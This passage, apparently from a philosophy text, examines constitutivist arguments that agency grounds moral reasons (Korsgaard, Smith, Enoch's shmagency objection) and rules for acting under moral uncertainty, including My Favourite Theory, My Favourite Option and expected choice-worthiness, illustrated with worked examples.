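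Researchers have also checked the argument with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each inference in a formal proof. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) translates Gewirth's reasoning into formal logic, and *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that the software helped reveal and fix some minor problems. This is useful evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises as formalised. But a proof assistant can't settle whether agents have to accept those premises, and the goalkeeper raises doubts about whether they do.

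### Korsgaard's argument from valuing to humanity

Korsgaard, who denies that the instrumental principle can stand alone, starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. Near the end of a long shift, Ruth feels a strong urge to go home. She can notice the urge and ask herself whether it is really a reason to leave. To answer, she needs some conception of herself that matters to her, such as being a nurse, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity. The argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs roughly as follows:

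1. I can't act without treating some considerations as reasons.
2. I can treat them as reasons only if I value myself under some description, such as nurse, mother or friend.
3. I could give up any particular one of these identities, but I need to have some, because I am a reflective being who can't act without reasons.
4. My reasons therefore come from my humanity, my capacity to reflect and choose ends, so I must value my own humanity.
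5. If my humanity makes my ends worth pursuing, then yours does the same for your ends, so I must value your humanity too.

The fourth step needs Korsgaard's claim that our humanity is the *source* of our reasons. It isn't enough that Ruth needs her humanity in order to value anything, because she also needs oxygen, and oxygen isn't what makes her work worthwhile. But people can act without believing that their humanity is the source of their reasons. Anna thinks that her patient's pain is bad in itself, and would be bad even if nobody had ever reflected on it. Malcolm could likewise think that his neighbour's misery is good in itself. Both may be wrong about where value comes from, but that doesn't stop them from acting.

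Korsgaard herself says that the argument up to the fourth step shows at most that you must value your own humanity. Edgar can accept a version of the fifth step, which looks like simple consistency, without changing how he acts. He can say that his humanity makes his ends reasons for him, and that Gail's humanity makes her ends reasons for her.

To block this reply, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. If Gail shouts at Edgar to stop because he is hurting her, he can't hear this as mere noise, because he understands that she is giving him a reason. But a chess player can also understand why a move would be good for her opponent, and this gives her a reason to prevent it. Korsgaard needs to show that Edgar must share Gail's reason, not just understand it, and her comparison with language doesn't seem to establish this.

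### Smith's argument from the ideal agent

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Michael Smith (2013) begins with what makes someone good at being an agent, rather than with what an agent must value. Some kinds of thing have a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals things without getting caught, but no pebble is better than another at being a pebble. An agent is someone who can realise her desires in the light of her beliefs, so a good agent is good at knowing the world and at getting what she wants. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities fully.

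1. An ideal agent knows the world she lives in and realises her desires.
2. These capacities can conflict, because she might want to hold a certain belief whether or not it is true.
3. She would be more coherent if she had an overriding desire not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge, so an ideal agent has this desire.
4. For similar reasons, she also wants to protect her future capacities, both for knowing the world and for realising her desires.
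5. It would be arbitrary to stop at her own capacities, so she wants to help others to have these capacities too, and not to interfere with their use of them.
6. People have reason to want what their ideal counterparts want, so everyone has reason to help and not to interfere.

Suppose Edgar wants to believe that he is a brilliant chess player. An ideal version of him would get what he wants, so he would believe it regardless of the evidence. But he would also believe it only if it were true, and no one can do both. A follower of Hume could say that an ideal agent has to accept this tension. Smith replies that we should agree only if no further mental state would reduce the tension, and he thinks the desire not to interfere would reduce it.

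However, a smaller change would also remove the conflict, without giving the ideal agent any desires about other people. She might just have no desires to hold beliefs regardless of their truth. A follower of Hume would dislike even this restriction, since it limits what a rational person may want.

The fifth step extends the requirement from protecting one's own capacities to protecting other people's. Smith supports it with an argument from symmetry, which he compares to one of Parfit's. Edgar directly controls his present beliefs and desires, but he doesn't directly control Gail's or the ones he will have next year. If being ideal now requires him to protect his future self's capacities, it should also require him to protect Gail's.

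But Edgar's future self differs from Gail in more than control, because the standard Smith began with measures how good *Edgar* is at being an agent. A toaster that will break tomorrow may be worse than one that will last for years, but a toaster is no worse because the one next to it breaks. Likewise, it makes sense to count Edgar's future failures against him, but it is much less obvious that Gail's failures make him a worse agent. If we say that he ought to care about Gail's failures anyway, we are relying on a moral idea that the notion of an ideal agent was supposed to explain.

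If the fifth step succeeded, it would have many moral implications. In one of Smith's examples, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and doesn't turn up because he no longer feels like going. He has given her a false belief, and she has wasted an evening she could have spent satisfying some other desire. Smith explains the wrongness of lying, cheating and free-riding in the same way. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless and that she can trust nobody outside the family wrongs her by damaging her capacities as they develop. The theory even seems to support one side of the disagreement between Anna and Ruth, because telling the dying man that his son survived would interfere with his knowledge of the world.

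### Why be an agent?

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch raised an objection that applies to all these arguments regardless of their details. Suppose that acting does require some aim, such as Korsgaard's aim of making oneself into a unified person. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without that aim, and to perform "shmactions" rather than actions. This person asks why he should be an agent instead.

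Enoch thinks the shmagent needs a reason to be an agent, just as the chess player in the collapsing building needed a reason to keep playing. If so, as Silverstein explains, constitutivism establishes only conditional claims of the form "if you have reason to be an agent, then you have reason to do this". The reason to be an agent would have to come from somewhere else, so constitutivism couldn't fully explain where reasons come from.

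Ferrero replies that agency is inescapable in a way that chess isn't. Every other activity, including chess, is also an exercise of agency. A chess player can step away from the game to consider whether to continue, but nobody can step outside agency to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is itself something agents do. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, but someone deciding whether to take a sleeping pill is still using the standards of agency. Ferrero says that a being truly indifferent to those standards couldn't challenge them, and that if it voiced Enoch's objection, it would be like a parrot taught to recite the words.

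Enoch had anticipated an appeal to inescapability, and suggested that a person who can't leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero doubts that this is possible, because pretending to act is itself acting, whereas someone forced at gunpoint to move chess pieces may only be pretending to play.

Enoch's more important reply is that something can be inescapable without having authority. We may be stuck with the aims of agency just as we may be stuck with certain desires, and Enoch (2010) argues in *Shmagency Revisited* that norms derived from those aims could be just as arbitrary. He also denies that it matters whether anyone could be a shmagent. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers rather than books corrupts the intellect. She may be undermining herself, but other philosophers who write papers still have to answer her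 argument.

Silverstein defends constitutivism but agrees that inescapability is the wrong defence. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but he can still leave. An agent can also sensibly ask whether to remain one. People ask this when they consider taking a nap, and a soldier asks it when he considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The norms of agency can settle such questions, sometimes in favour of ceasing to be an agent. But Silverstein denies that there are further questions about reasons to ask from outside agency, since only agents have reasons.

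*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency could ground reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This seems right as a point about explanation. Our ability to feel pain can explain why we have reason to avoid hot stoves, even if we have no reason to have that ability.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, still thinks nobody has answered Enoch, because a shmagent already outside agency could consider whether to enter it. But it is hard to see what such a being would be asking for if it had no use for reasons. Leffler is more convincing when he argues that those who say we should be agents because agency is valuable also need to explain how much we should care about that value compared with others.

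Replies based on what agents can't avoid work best when the definition of agency demands very little. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to guide one's conduct by what one takes to be reasons, and to ask for and give them. Edgar needs this capacity to argue with anyone, but he has it and is still an egoist. If a philosopher adds to the definition that agents value everyone's humanity, Edgar can reply that he has never been an agent in that sense, and that he has still asked for reasons and gone about his life. Agency seems easy to do without if its definition is demanding enough to include morality.

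### Whether every agent needs the same things

Sharon Street thinks that being an agent does not commit a person to any particular values. In her view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values they start with, so nobody can derive moral reasons merely from the fact that someone values something.

She also argues that a claim such as "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" is ambiguous. It might mean that every agent has a reason to value her humanity that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. But Korsgaard wanted to explain reasons without assuming any that exist independently of us. Or it might be a claim about the meaning of "agent", like the claim that parents must have children, which doesn't give anyone a reason to have children. On this reading, someone who doesn't value his humanity isn't an agent, but he hasn't made a mistake.

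In 2019 Sem de Maagt tried to answer Street using the instrumental principle, which she accepts. Most instrumental reasons depend on a particular end, so you can escape them by giving up that end. But de Maagt points out that some means, such as being alive, are necessary for any end at all. If you give up one end, you still need to be alive to pursue another. So every agent has a reason to want to be alive, whatever her ends are. De Maagt calls such reasons categorical instrumental reasons.

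This avoids Street's dilemma because it doesn't assume any independent moral truths and still gives the agent a reason, at least from the agent's own point of view. De Maagt argues that if Street rejects it, she must also reject the instrumental principle, which her own theory depends on.

He supports the principle with a case from James Skidmore. A man says he is going to spend the weekend at the beach. He knows he can get there only by bus, but he refuses to take the bus and keeps talking happily about his weekend. After a while we no longer understand what he means by saying he intends to go. The instrumental principle seems to be part of having an end, which makes it the best candidate for a norm that comes with agency. But Malcolm already follows the principle when he looks for a reliable vandal.

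It is difficult to get much more out of the principle. Even someone planning suicide has to be alive to carry out his plan, as de Maagt notes, but this gives him a reason to stay alive only until he has done it. An explorer who wants only to plant a flag at the South Pole needs food for the outward journey, but the principle gives her no reason to save any for the way back. De Maagt hopes to add to the list of things every agent needs, for example some amount of freedom, though he says the amount depends on how we understand freedom and agency.

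He also accepts that we need a further argument to get from valuing our own lives to respecting other people's. The instrumental principle can't provide that argument by itself. Suppose Edgar and Gail are adrift in a lifeboat with only enough water to keep one of them alive until help comes. Each needs the water to pursue any future end, so each has a reason of de Maagt's kind to take it. If we apply the principle consistently to both of them, it gives Edgar a reason to drink Gail's share and Gail a reason to stop him.

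## Whether doubt about ethics should affect what one does

Even if reasoning alone can't show Ruth which ethical theory is right, it might still show her how to act while she is unsure. This should be easier than persuading Edgar, because Ruth already wants to do what is right. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating that wish as an end like any other. They describe a morally conscientious person as someone who prefers acting rightly to acting wrongly and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Such a person has ends and credences, so she can choose well or badly relative to them. However, several philosophers deny that her moral doubts should affect what she does.

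### Three senses of "should"

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, uses an example to separate three things people can mean by "should". John's sixteen-year-old daughter wants to take the morning-after pill. He has two pills in front of him. He believes that pill A is an aspirin and pill B is the morning-after pill, but he has them the wrong way round. He is also sure that giving her the morning-after pill would be wrong. Assume that he is mistaken about this too and ought to help her.

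Relative to the facts, John should give her pill A. Relative to his factual beliefs, he should give her pill B, which he believes is the morning-after pill. Relative to all his beliefs, including his moral ones, he should give her neither.

Hardly anyone objects to the sense of "should" that depends on factual beliefs. Jill, a doctor choosing between three drugs, should prescribe the one she knows is not the best, because one of the other two would kill her patient and she can't tell which. The dispute is about the sense that also depends on moral beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues call an option "appropriate" if a person should choose it in this sense.

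### Poison and steak

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) sets out the main argument for this sense before rejecting it. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she thinks contains sweetener, though it might contain arsenic. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She would enjoy the steak more and thinks eating it is permissible, but she isn't certain.

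Suppose Carla puts the chance of arsenic at 30%, and Martha thinks it 30% likely that killing animals for food is gravely wrong. Carla would be reckless to use the syrup just to make a cake taste better. Martha would also be accepting a 30% chance of doing something terrible for a nicer meal, when she has a harmless alternative. It seems arbitrary to let Martha ignore the moral risk if Carla can't ignore the risk of arsenic.

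The argument is even more persuasive when caution requires no sacrifice. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally, but it might. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so it seems she should choose the risotto.

Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* describes a related argument about guidance. Telling Carla to add the syrup only if it is sweetener doesn't help her, because she doesn't know whether it is. Telling Martha to eat the steak only if doing so is permissible is unhelpful for the same reason.

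An act can be appropriate even when the person doing it knows it is wrong. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, a doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would give the woman a welfare of 50 or the chimpanzee a welfare of 100, and whichever got none would die. Splitting the vial equally would give them 49 each. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. If it doesn't count, she should give the woman everything, since 50 is more than 49. If it counts fully, she should give the chimpanzee everything, since 100 is more than the combined 98 from splitting the vial. She therefore knows that splitting it is slightly wrong, but it is the only option that doesn't risk a serious wrong.

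Weatherson shows why we should keep the two notions apart. Suppose an act is *wrong* whenever it might be wrong and the person has an alternative that is certainly permissible. If Martha accepts this principle and notices that she has some doubt about the steak, she can deduce that eating it is definitely wrong. She could then never be merely unsure, which is absurd. The doctor avoids this problem because she can call splitting the vial appropriate without changing her mind about whether it is right.

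### Whether false moral beliefs excuse

Harman's main objection concerns blame. She imagines a woman who gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is the cure for his illness. The woman isn't to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. Harman then imagines Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are at stake. If what he should do depends on his moral beliefs as well as his factual ones, then he too did what he should have done and isn't to blame. But Harman thinks that Max obviously is to blame, so she concludes that his moral beliefs can't determine what he should do.

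In her view, the two cases differ because the wife doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, whereas Max knows that he is killing innocent people. People deserve blame for wrongdoing that comes from caring too little about what actually matters, such as other people's lives, and Max cares too little whatever he believes about loyalty. Weatherson supports this with the example of a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, and sees nothing wrong with it. If he later realises his mistake, he should feel guilty and ashamed. If a woman takes her husband to a good restaurant and he falls ill because it received bad supplies that day, she should feel sorry that he fell ill, but she has nothing to reproach herself for.

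Harman extends the objection to people who are only unsure. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If the wrong is grave enough, caution about moral risks implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused. Harman compares Bob with a slaveholder who has a 10% credence that beating his slaves is gravely wrong. She thinks the slaveholder should certainly stop because he knows what he is doing to them, not because of his 10% credence.

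Bob's case is awkward for anyone who thinks people should hedge against moral error, because hedging takes bad doctrines into account as readily as good ones. One answer is that 10% is far too high. Sepielli (2017) replies to Harman by considering how probable moral claims are given a person's evidence, not how confident the person is. This helps with Bob if the speeches gave him no good evidence. Harman had already considered a version of this answer. She thinks that if we can be justified in believing moral claims because people we trust make them, then someone who grew up among mafiosi might be justified in believing what Max believes, but she would still blame Max for the killings.

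MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone. They say the doctor with the vial deserves praise because she tried hard to work out what was right and took every consideration into account. They also judge how well a person's choices fit her moral beliefs separately from whether those beliefs are true, so Max can do well by one standard and terribly by the other.

This suggests that Harman's argument is weakest where it links blame to what a person should do. If "should" has several senses that depend on the person's state of mind, blame may be tied to the one that depends only on factual beliefs. We could then say that killing was appropriate for Max given everything he believed, and still blame him for it. Harman replies that a "should" that depends on all of a person's beliefs would be uninteresting. She compares it to asking what Nora should believe about the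 age of the earth if she considered only the opinion of Tom, who thinks it is 6,000 years old, and ignored the scientists. But Nora would be leaving out most of her evidence, whereas Martha is trying to take account of everything she believes. Sepielli makes a better case, arguing that this sense is interesting because it describes a person's best attempt to do what she really has reason to do. Martha needs to know before dinner what her best attempt would be, whether or not she could be blamed afterwards.

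Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, presents psychological evidence about what people outside philosophy think. One set of findings confirmed that uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values are separate psychological dimensions, much as philosophers assume. In work on how people update their judgements of blame, Theisen and James Andow also found that laypeople did not treat moral ignorance as an excuse. Theisen takes this to cast doubt on whether laypeople think moral uncertainty should affect decisions. The finding fits Harman's view of Max. But someone who has never doubted a false moral view is in a different position from Martha, who has a doubt and could act on it, so we can infer little about her from the finding.

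### Caring about people and caring about doing right

Weatherson's own objection concerns motives. Martha doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if eating meat is permissible, she doesn't have to. So her only reason for ordering tofu would be a wish to avoid doing wrong, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds something unpleasant in this wish. He thinks a good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, not because jumping in is right. Following Michael Smith, he calls concern with rightness for its own sake a fetish.

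Weatherson finds the same oddity in choices that affect only oneself. Bruce can spend the evening at an art gallery or play video games with his friends, which he would enjoy more. He is almost sure that a good life consists of health, happiness and friendship, but he worries that "higher" pleasures such as art might count for more. Weatherson thinks it is perfectly rational for him to play the games. Bruce's only motive for going to the gallery would be a desire for his own welfare, whatever that is, rather than a desire for the things that actually make his life go well.

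MacAskill and colleagues change a similar example so that caution requires no sacrifice. A man can walk home by either of two equally long routes, one of which passes great buildings that he knows he won't enjoy. If he thinks that seeing beautiful things might make his life better even when he doesn't enjoy them, he may as well take the route past the buildings. They also deny that people have to choose between caring about others and caring about doing right. Someone who cared only about what she currently believes to be important would have no motive to change her concerns if she found out that she was wrong.

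Weatherson's concessions weaken his objection further. He accepts that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might take advantage of other people's efforts. He also accepts that it would be immoral for someone to eat beef if she believed that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul and thought that cows might have souls. His view therefore implies that Martha should order the tofu if she is unsure whether cows have souls, but needn't if she is unsure whether their suffering matters. Yet concern for the cow could move her in both cases. A person who wonders how much an animal's pain matters doesn't seem to be making a fetish of rightness.

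Hedden (2016), in *Does MITE Make Right?*, draws a different contrast between the two kinds of doubt. Some facts are impossible to find out even in principle, while moral truths are in principle accessible to anyone who thinks hard enough. But mathematical truths are accessible in the same way. Suppose an engineer is only 70% sure of the long calculation that shows her bridge is safe. She could in principle remove her doubt just by thinking, but if she has no time to check, she would be reckless to open the bridge. Hedden also argues that the search for a theory of how to act under moral uncertainty is doomed, partly because the most natural proposal, averaging across theories, faces two devastating problems. Whether averaging can work depends on how one compares what is at stake under each theory.

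### Presents from an angel and a devil

Podgorski argues that ignoring moral doubt leads to mistakes even in simple choices. In Podgorski's example, Heloise finds an angel on her doorstep with a present. The angel is honest, knows exactly what is good and bad, and tells her that something good will happen if she opens the present. She shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two animals make, so it must contain either an azzip or a buzzip. Heloise thinks two theories of value equally likely, and the table shows how good it would be to release each animal.

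| | If theory A is true | If theory B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Azzip | +1 | −2 |
| Buzzip | −2 | +1 |

She should open the box. If A is true, the angel has brought an azzip, and if B is true, it has brought a buzzip, so the result is +1 either way.

Suppose that theory A is true and that only Heloise's factual uncertainty matters. She thinks each animal equally likely, so the expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and she should leave it closed. If a devil had brought her a present and truthfully told her it would make something very bad happen, the calculation would be the same, although she could be sure that opening it would be worth −2.

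Averaging the two theories' separate results doesn't help, because theory B also gives −0.5. Heloise has to take into account that what is in the box depends on which theory is true. Podgorski argues that people who already give weight to moral doubts can easily include this in their calculations, while those who exclude such doubts have no equally easy solution. They could tell Heloise to work out the odds as if she knew theory A were true, which would make her certain that the angel's box contains an azzip. But she doesn't believe this, so the advice would no longer be based on her own factual beliefs.

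Harman discusses a similar case, in which an oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to push a green button. Because Arthur has many false moral views, he concludes that pushing it must do one of several things that are in fact wrong. According to Harman's theory, he shouldn't push it and apparently deserves blame if he does, which she admits might seem bizarre. Similar cases are common in ordinary life, where people often learn from someone they trust that an act is good but not exactly what it will bring about.

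### Doubt about the rule itself

Ruth could also doubt whatever rule she adopts for acting under moral uncertainty. Weatherson imagines someone with three bad options and credences in three moral theories. One option has a 60% chance of being permissible, the highest of the three, but the worst average value, because one theory counts it as terrible. Another has the best average value but only a 40% chance of being permissible. Ted Lockhart would choose the option most likely to be permissible, and Sepielli, in his earlier work, would choose the one with the best average value. The person in the example can't decide who is right, so she picks the third option because neither philosopher ranks it last. She is now using a rule for choosing between rules, and she could doubt that rule too.

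Weatherson concludes that every theorist eventually has to hold people to a standard they might sincerely reject. He thinks it is better for that standard to concern what is really valuable than to be a technical procedure for handling doubt.

MacAskill and colleagues answer that although a person could be unsure at any given level, it doesn't follow that she could be unsure at every level at once. Even doubt at the fourth level is hard to understand. They sketch a solution in which she goes up the levels and follows the first theory she has no doubts about. They admit that this gives no answer to someone with doubts at every level, and they accept that any theory will impose some requirement on people whether or not they believe it. The same is true outside ethics, since nobody would conclude that Carla may use the syrup just because she had doubts about decision theory.

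The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a way to get an answer even if the doubts never end. Suppose that an option scores 0 on one theory and 10 on another, on a shared scale, and that Ruth gives the theories equal credence. She is also evenly divided between two rules for combining the scores. One rule takes the average, which is 5. The other, more cautious rule takes the point halfway between the average and the lowest score, which is 2.5. Since she is unsure whether the option deserves 5 or 2.5, she applies both rules to these numbers and gets 3.75 and about 3.13. Applying them again gives about 3.44 and 3.28. With each round the two numbers get closer to 3⅓, so she can give the option that score without deciding which rule is correct.

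This doesn't work for every pair of rules. If Ruth were torn between always taking the lowest score and always taking the highest, she would get 0 and 10 at every level. The method also needs scores that are comparable across theories, which some theories may not provide.

### Whether moral doubt is a kind of belief

All these proposals assume that people can have credences, or degrees of belief, in moral claims. Non-cognitivists think that moral judgements aren't beliefs. On their view, judging that lying is wrong is more like disapproving of lying, and disapproval, like Hume's passions, can't be true or false. If they are right, it is unclear how Ruth could have a credence of 0.6 that lying to her patient is wrong.

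Ruth can disapprove more or less strongly, so a non-cognitivist might say that the strength of her disapproval is her degree of confidence. But she may be certain that a white lie about a haircut is slightly wrong, and only half sure that lying to a dying man is very wrong. The strength of one attitude can't measure both how sure she is and how serious she thinks the wrong is. Michael Smith raised this problem for non-cognitivists, and Sepielli tried to solve it with two scales. How strongly Ruth favours blaming people for an act would measure how sure she is that it is wrong, and the severity of the blame she favours would measure how wrong she thinks it is.

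Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson have argued against this solution. One difficulty is that credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 100%. If Ruth is 60% sure that lying is wrong, she must be 40% sure that it isn't, whereas someone could strongly favour both blaming a liar and letting him off. *Moral Uncertainty*, which Bykvist co-wrote, treats the issue as a serious problem for non-cognitivism, because people plainly are unsure about ethics. Theisen's remaining finding complicates this a little. Most philosophical work on moral uncertainty assumes that there is a moral truth to be unsure about, and he tested whether laypeople share this assumption. He found that their understanding differed from the philosophers'. Some people may therefore feel torn about what to do without thinking that there is a fact they have missed. If a non-cognitivist can explain that feeling but not credences,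 she can still advise people who are torn, but she can't tell them to weigh each theory by how likely it is to be true.

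## Acting on the likeliest theory or on expected value across theories

Suppose Ruth can have credences in moral claims, and she gives 60% to her own view that lying is always wrong and 40% to Anna's utilitarianism. She still needs a rule for turning these credences into a decision. Catholic theologians argued about such rules in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but philosophers paid the problem little attention until the end of the twentieth. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) compares the main candidates using the case of Kira, who is ordering dinner.

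Kira can have a pork pie, linguine with clams or a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four moral views.

| View | Kira's credence | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters, including pigs but not clams | 30% | Linguine |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
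| Eating pork is always forbidden | 20% | Linguine, lentil curry |

The three views about welfare are forms of utilitarianism, so each permits only the dish that produces the most welfare among the creatures it counts. Kira could use any of these rules:

- My Favourite Theory: an option is appropriate if and only if the theory she has most credence in permits it.
- My Favourite Option: an option is appropriate if and only if no other option is more likely to be permissible.
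- Maximise expected choice-worthiness: an option is appropriate if and only if no other option has a higher average choice-worthiness across the theories, weighted by her credence in each.

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira would choose the pork pie, because she has most credence in the view that only human welfare matters. Under My Favourite Option, she would choose the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible (30% + 20%), compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. The table doesn't contain enough information to work out expected choice-worthiness, but Newberry and Ord think maximising it would plausibly lead her to choose the curry. It is the only dish that involves neither pork nor the killing of animals whose welfare might matter.

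### How to count theories

My Favourite Theory is easy to use, and Kira never has to compare how much is at stake on different theories. Edward Gracely proposed it in the 1990s, and Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more careful version in 2014. MacAskill and Ord raise several objections in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), some of which the more careful version answers.

A person who acts on the likeliest theory needs a rule for ties. John, for example, is evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either one whenever he likes, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday because the pro-life view permits it, and punish himself on Thursday because the pro-choice view permits that. Gustafsson and Torpman don't let him follow whichever of the tied theories he has violated more recently, so after the sabotage he can't switch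 to the pro-choice view. If a person's likeliest theory permits two options but a less likely theory forbids one of them, they say she should let the second-likeliest theory decide, and if that permits both options too, the third-likeliest, and so on.

A more serious objection is that the rule depends on how one counts theories. Suppose you have 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If you divide your credence in utilitarianism equally among ten versions of it, you have 9% credence in each, and egoism becomes your favourite theory. Under My Favourite Theory, you should then do what egoism recommends, even if it is wrong according to all ten versions of utilitarianism. You would be doing something you are 90% sure is wrong, only because you had divided utilitarianism into versions.

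Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if and only if you are sure they will never disagree about a choice you face. This test makes the number of theories definite and ignores purely verbal distinctions. But most distinctions between moral theories make a difference in some possible choice, and people can rarely be certain that they will never face that choice.

In MacAskill and Ord's example, Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She isn't sure how much extra weight to give to benefits for the worse off, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism, with 1% in each. She has to choose between a larger total benefit distributed unequally and a slightly smaller one distributed equally. Under every version of prioritarianism, she should choose the equal distribution. But the versions differ in a few rare cases, so they count as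 separate theories by the proposed test, and utilitarianism is the theory she finds most likely. If she acts on it, she will choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

One could instead group theories whenever they agree about the choice at hand. Tracy would then get the right answer, but the rule would be almost the same as My Favourite Option. Gustafsson himself later argued against My Favourite Theory for a different reason, involving sequences of choices.

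### Ignoring what is at stake

My Favourite Option adds up the credences of all the theories that permit an option, so counting utilitarianism as one theory or ten makes no difference. However, it ignores how seriously wrong an option might be. In another of MacAskill and Ord's cases, someone can seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. She has 51% credence that harming people is no worse than failing to prevent the same harm, in which case refusing would be slightly wrong. She has 49% credence that there is an important difference, in which case harming them would be gravely wrong. Both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option tell her to harm them. MacAskill and Ord call this reckless, because refusing would only slightly raise her chance of acting wrongly and would avoid a large risk of acting terribly.

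The case of the doctor with one vial and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee, is a problem for both rules too. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong according to every theory the doctor considers possible, so neither rule can recommend it. Either rule would let her give the whole vial to one patient, with a 50% chance of doing something extremely wrong. Anyone who thinks she should split the vial has to reject every rule that recommends only options that are best according to some theory.

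My Favourite Option can also lead people to make cyclical choices. Suppose that A− is a slightly worse version of A, and that Ursula has almost equal credence in three theories, which rank four options from best to worst as follows:

- 33% credence: A, A−, C, B
- 33% credence: C, B, A, A−
- 34% credence: B, A, A−, C

Ursula has A, and someone offers to swap it for B. Theories with a combined credence of 67% prefer B, so she accepts. She then swaps B for C, which has 66% on its side, and C for A−, which has 67%. She now has A−, which all three theories rank below A. As with the dean and his three contracts, someone who knew about all the offers in advance could stop after one swap, but MacAskill and Ord note that looking ahead doesn't protect people in more complicated cases. This happens because the rule uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. If Ursula ranked options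 by their average score on a common scale, each swap she accepted would raise that score, so no series of swaps could take her back to A or down to A−.

### Averaging across theories

The expected choice-worthiness of an option A is

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where p₁ is the person's credence in one theory, CW₁(A) is the choice-worthiness of A according to that theory, and so on for the others. The formula has the same form as the one for expected utility, with credences in theories in place of the probabilities of outcomes. MacAskill and Ord recommend it only when the theories provide interval scales and one can compare choice-worthiness between them.

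To apply the formula to Kira's dinner, we have to make up some numbers. Let the pleasure of eating be worth 3 for the pie, 2 for the linguine and 1 for the curry. Let the pig's suffering be worth −20 and the clams' suffering −15 on the views that count them. On the view that forbids pork, let the pie have a choice-worthiness of −50 and the other dishes 0.

| | Human welfare (40%) | Vertebrate welfare (30%) | All animal welfare (10%) | No pork (20%) | Expected choice-worthiness |
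|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 3 | −17 | −17 | −50 | −15.6 |
| Linguine | 2 | 2 | −13 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lentil curry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The pie does badly with almost any reasonable numbers, but the curry and the linguine are close. With these credences, the curry beats the linguine only if the clams' suffering counts for more than 8, or eight times the pleasure Kira would give up by ordering the curry. That is plausible if clams suffer at all, since a plate of linguine may contain a dozen of them. But someone who thought a clam's suffering would be very slight even if it counted should order the linguine. So Newberry and Ord's verdict is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the credences alone.

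Ibo van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a government considering a lockdown during a pandemic. The government has 30% credence in utilitarianism, 50% in a theory of social justice that gives special weight to the most vulnerable, and 20% in a libertarian theory. With the scores he assigns, a full lockdown has an expected choice-worthiness of 31, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown have 26 each. If we doubled all the libertarian scores, no lockdown would have the highest expected choice-worthiness, at 38, so the decision depends on how we compare the stakes across theories.

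He also objects that a government owes its citizens a justification based on moral reasons, and that one average being higher than another doesn't seem to be such a reason. This objection matters more for governments than for Kira, who doesn't owe anyone a justification for what she eats. But sometimes a person can explain the calculation. The doctor could tell the woman's family that she split the vial because giving all of it to either patient might have been a terrible wrong, and they could understand this even if they disagreed.

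### The analogy with factual uncertainty

MacAskill and Ord's main positive argument is that maximising expected utility is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, so we should handle moral uncertainty the same way. They think a special rule for doubts about ethics would be arbitrary, since we don't use one decision rule for doubts about biology and another for doubts about history.

MacAskill and Ord argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. They compare this to betting on a digit of π. Suppose someone offers you a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit is a 7. The digit isn't a matter of chance, but unless you have worked it out, your credence that it is a 7 should be about 10%, and you should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet.

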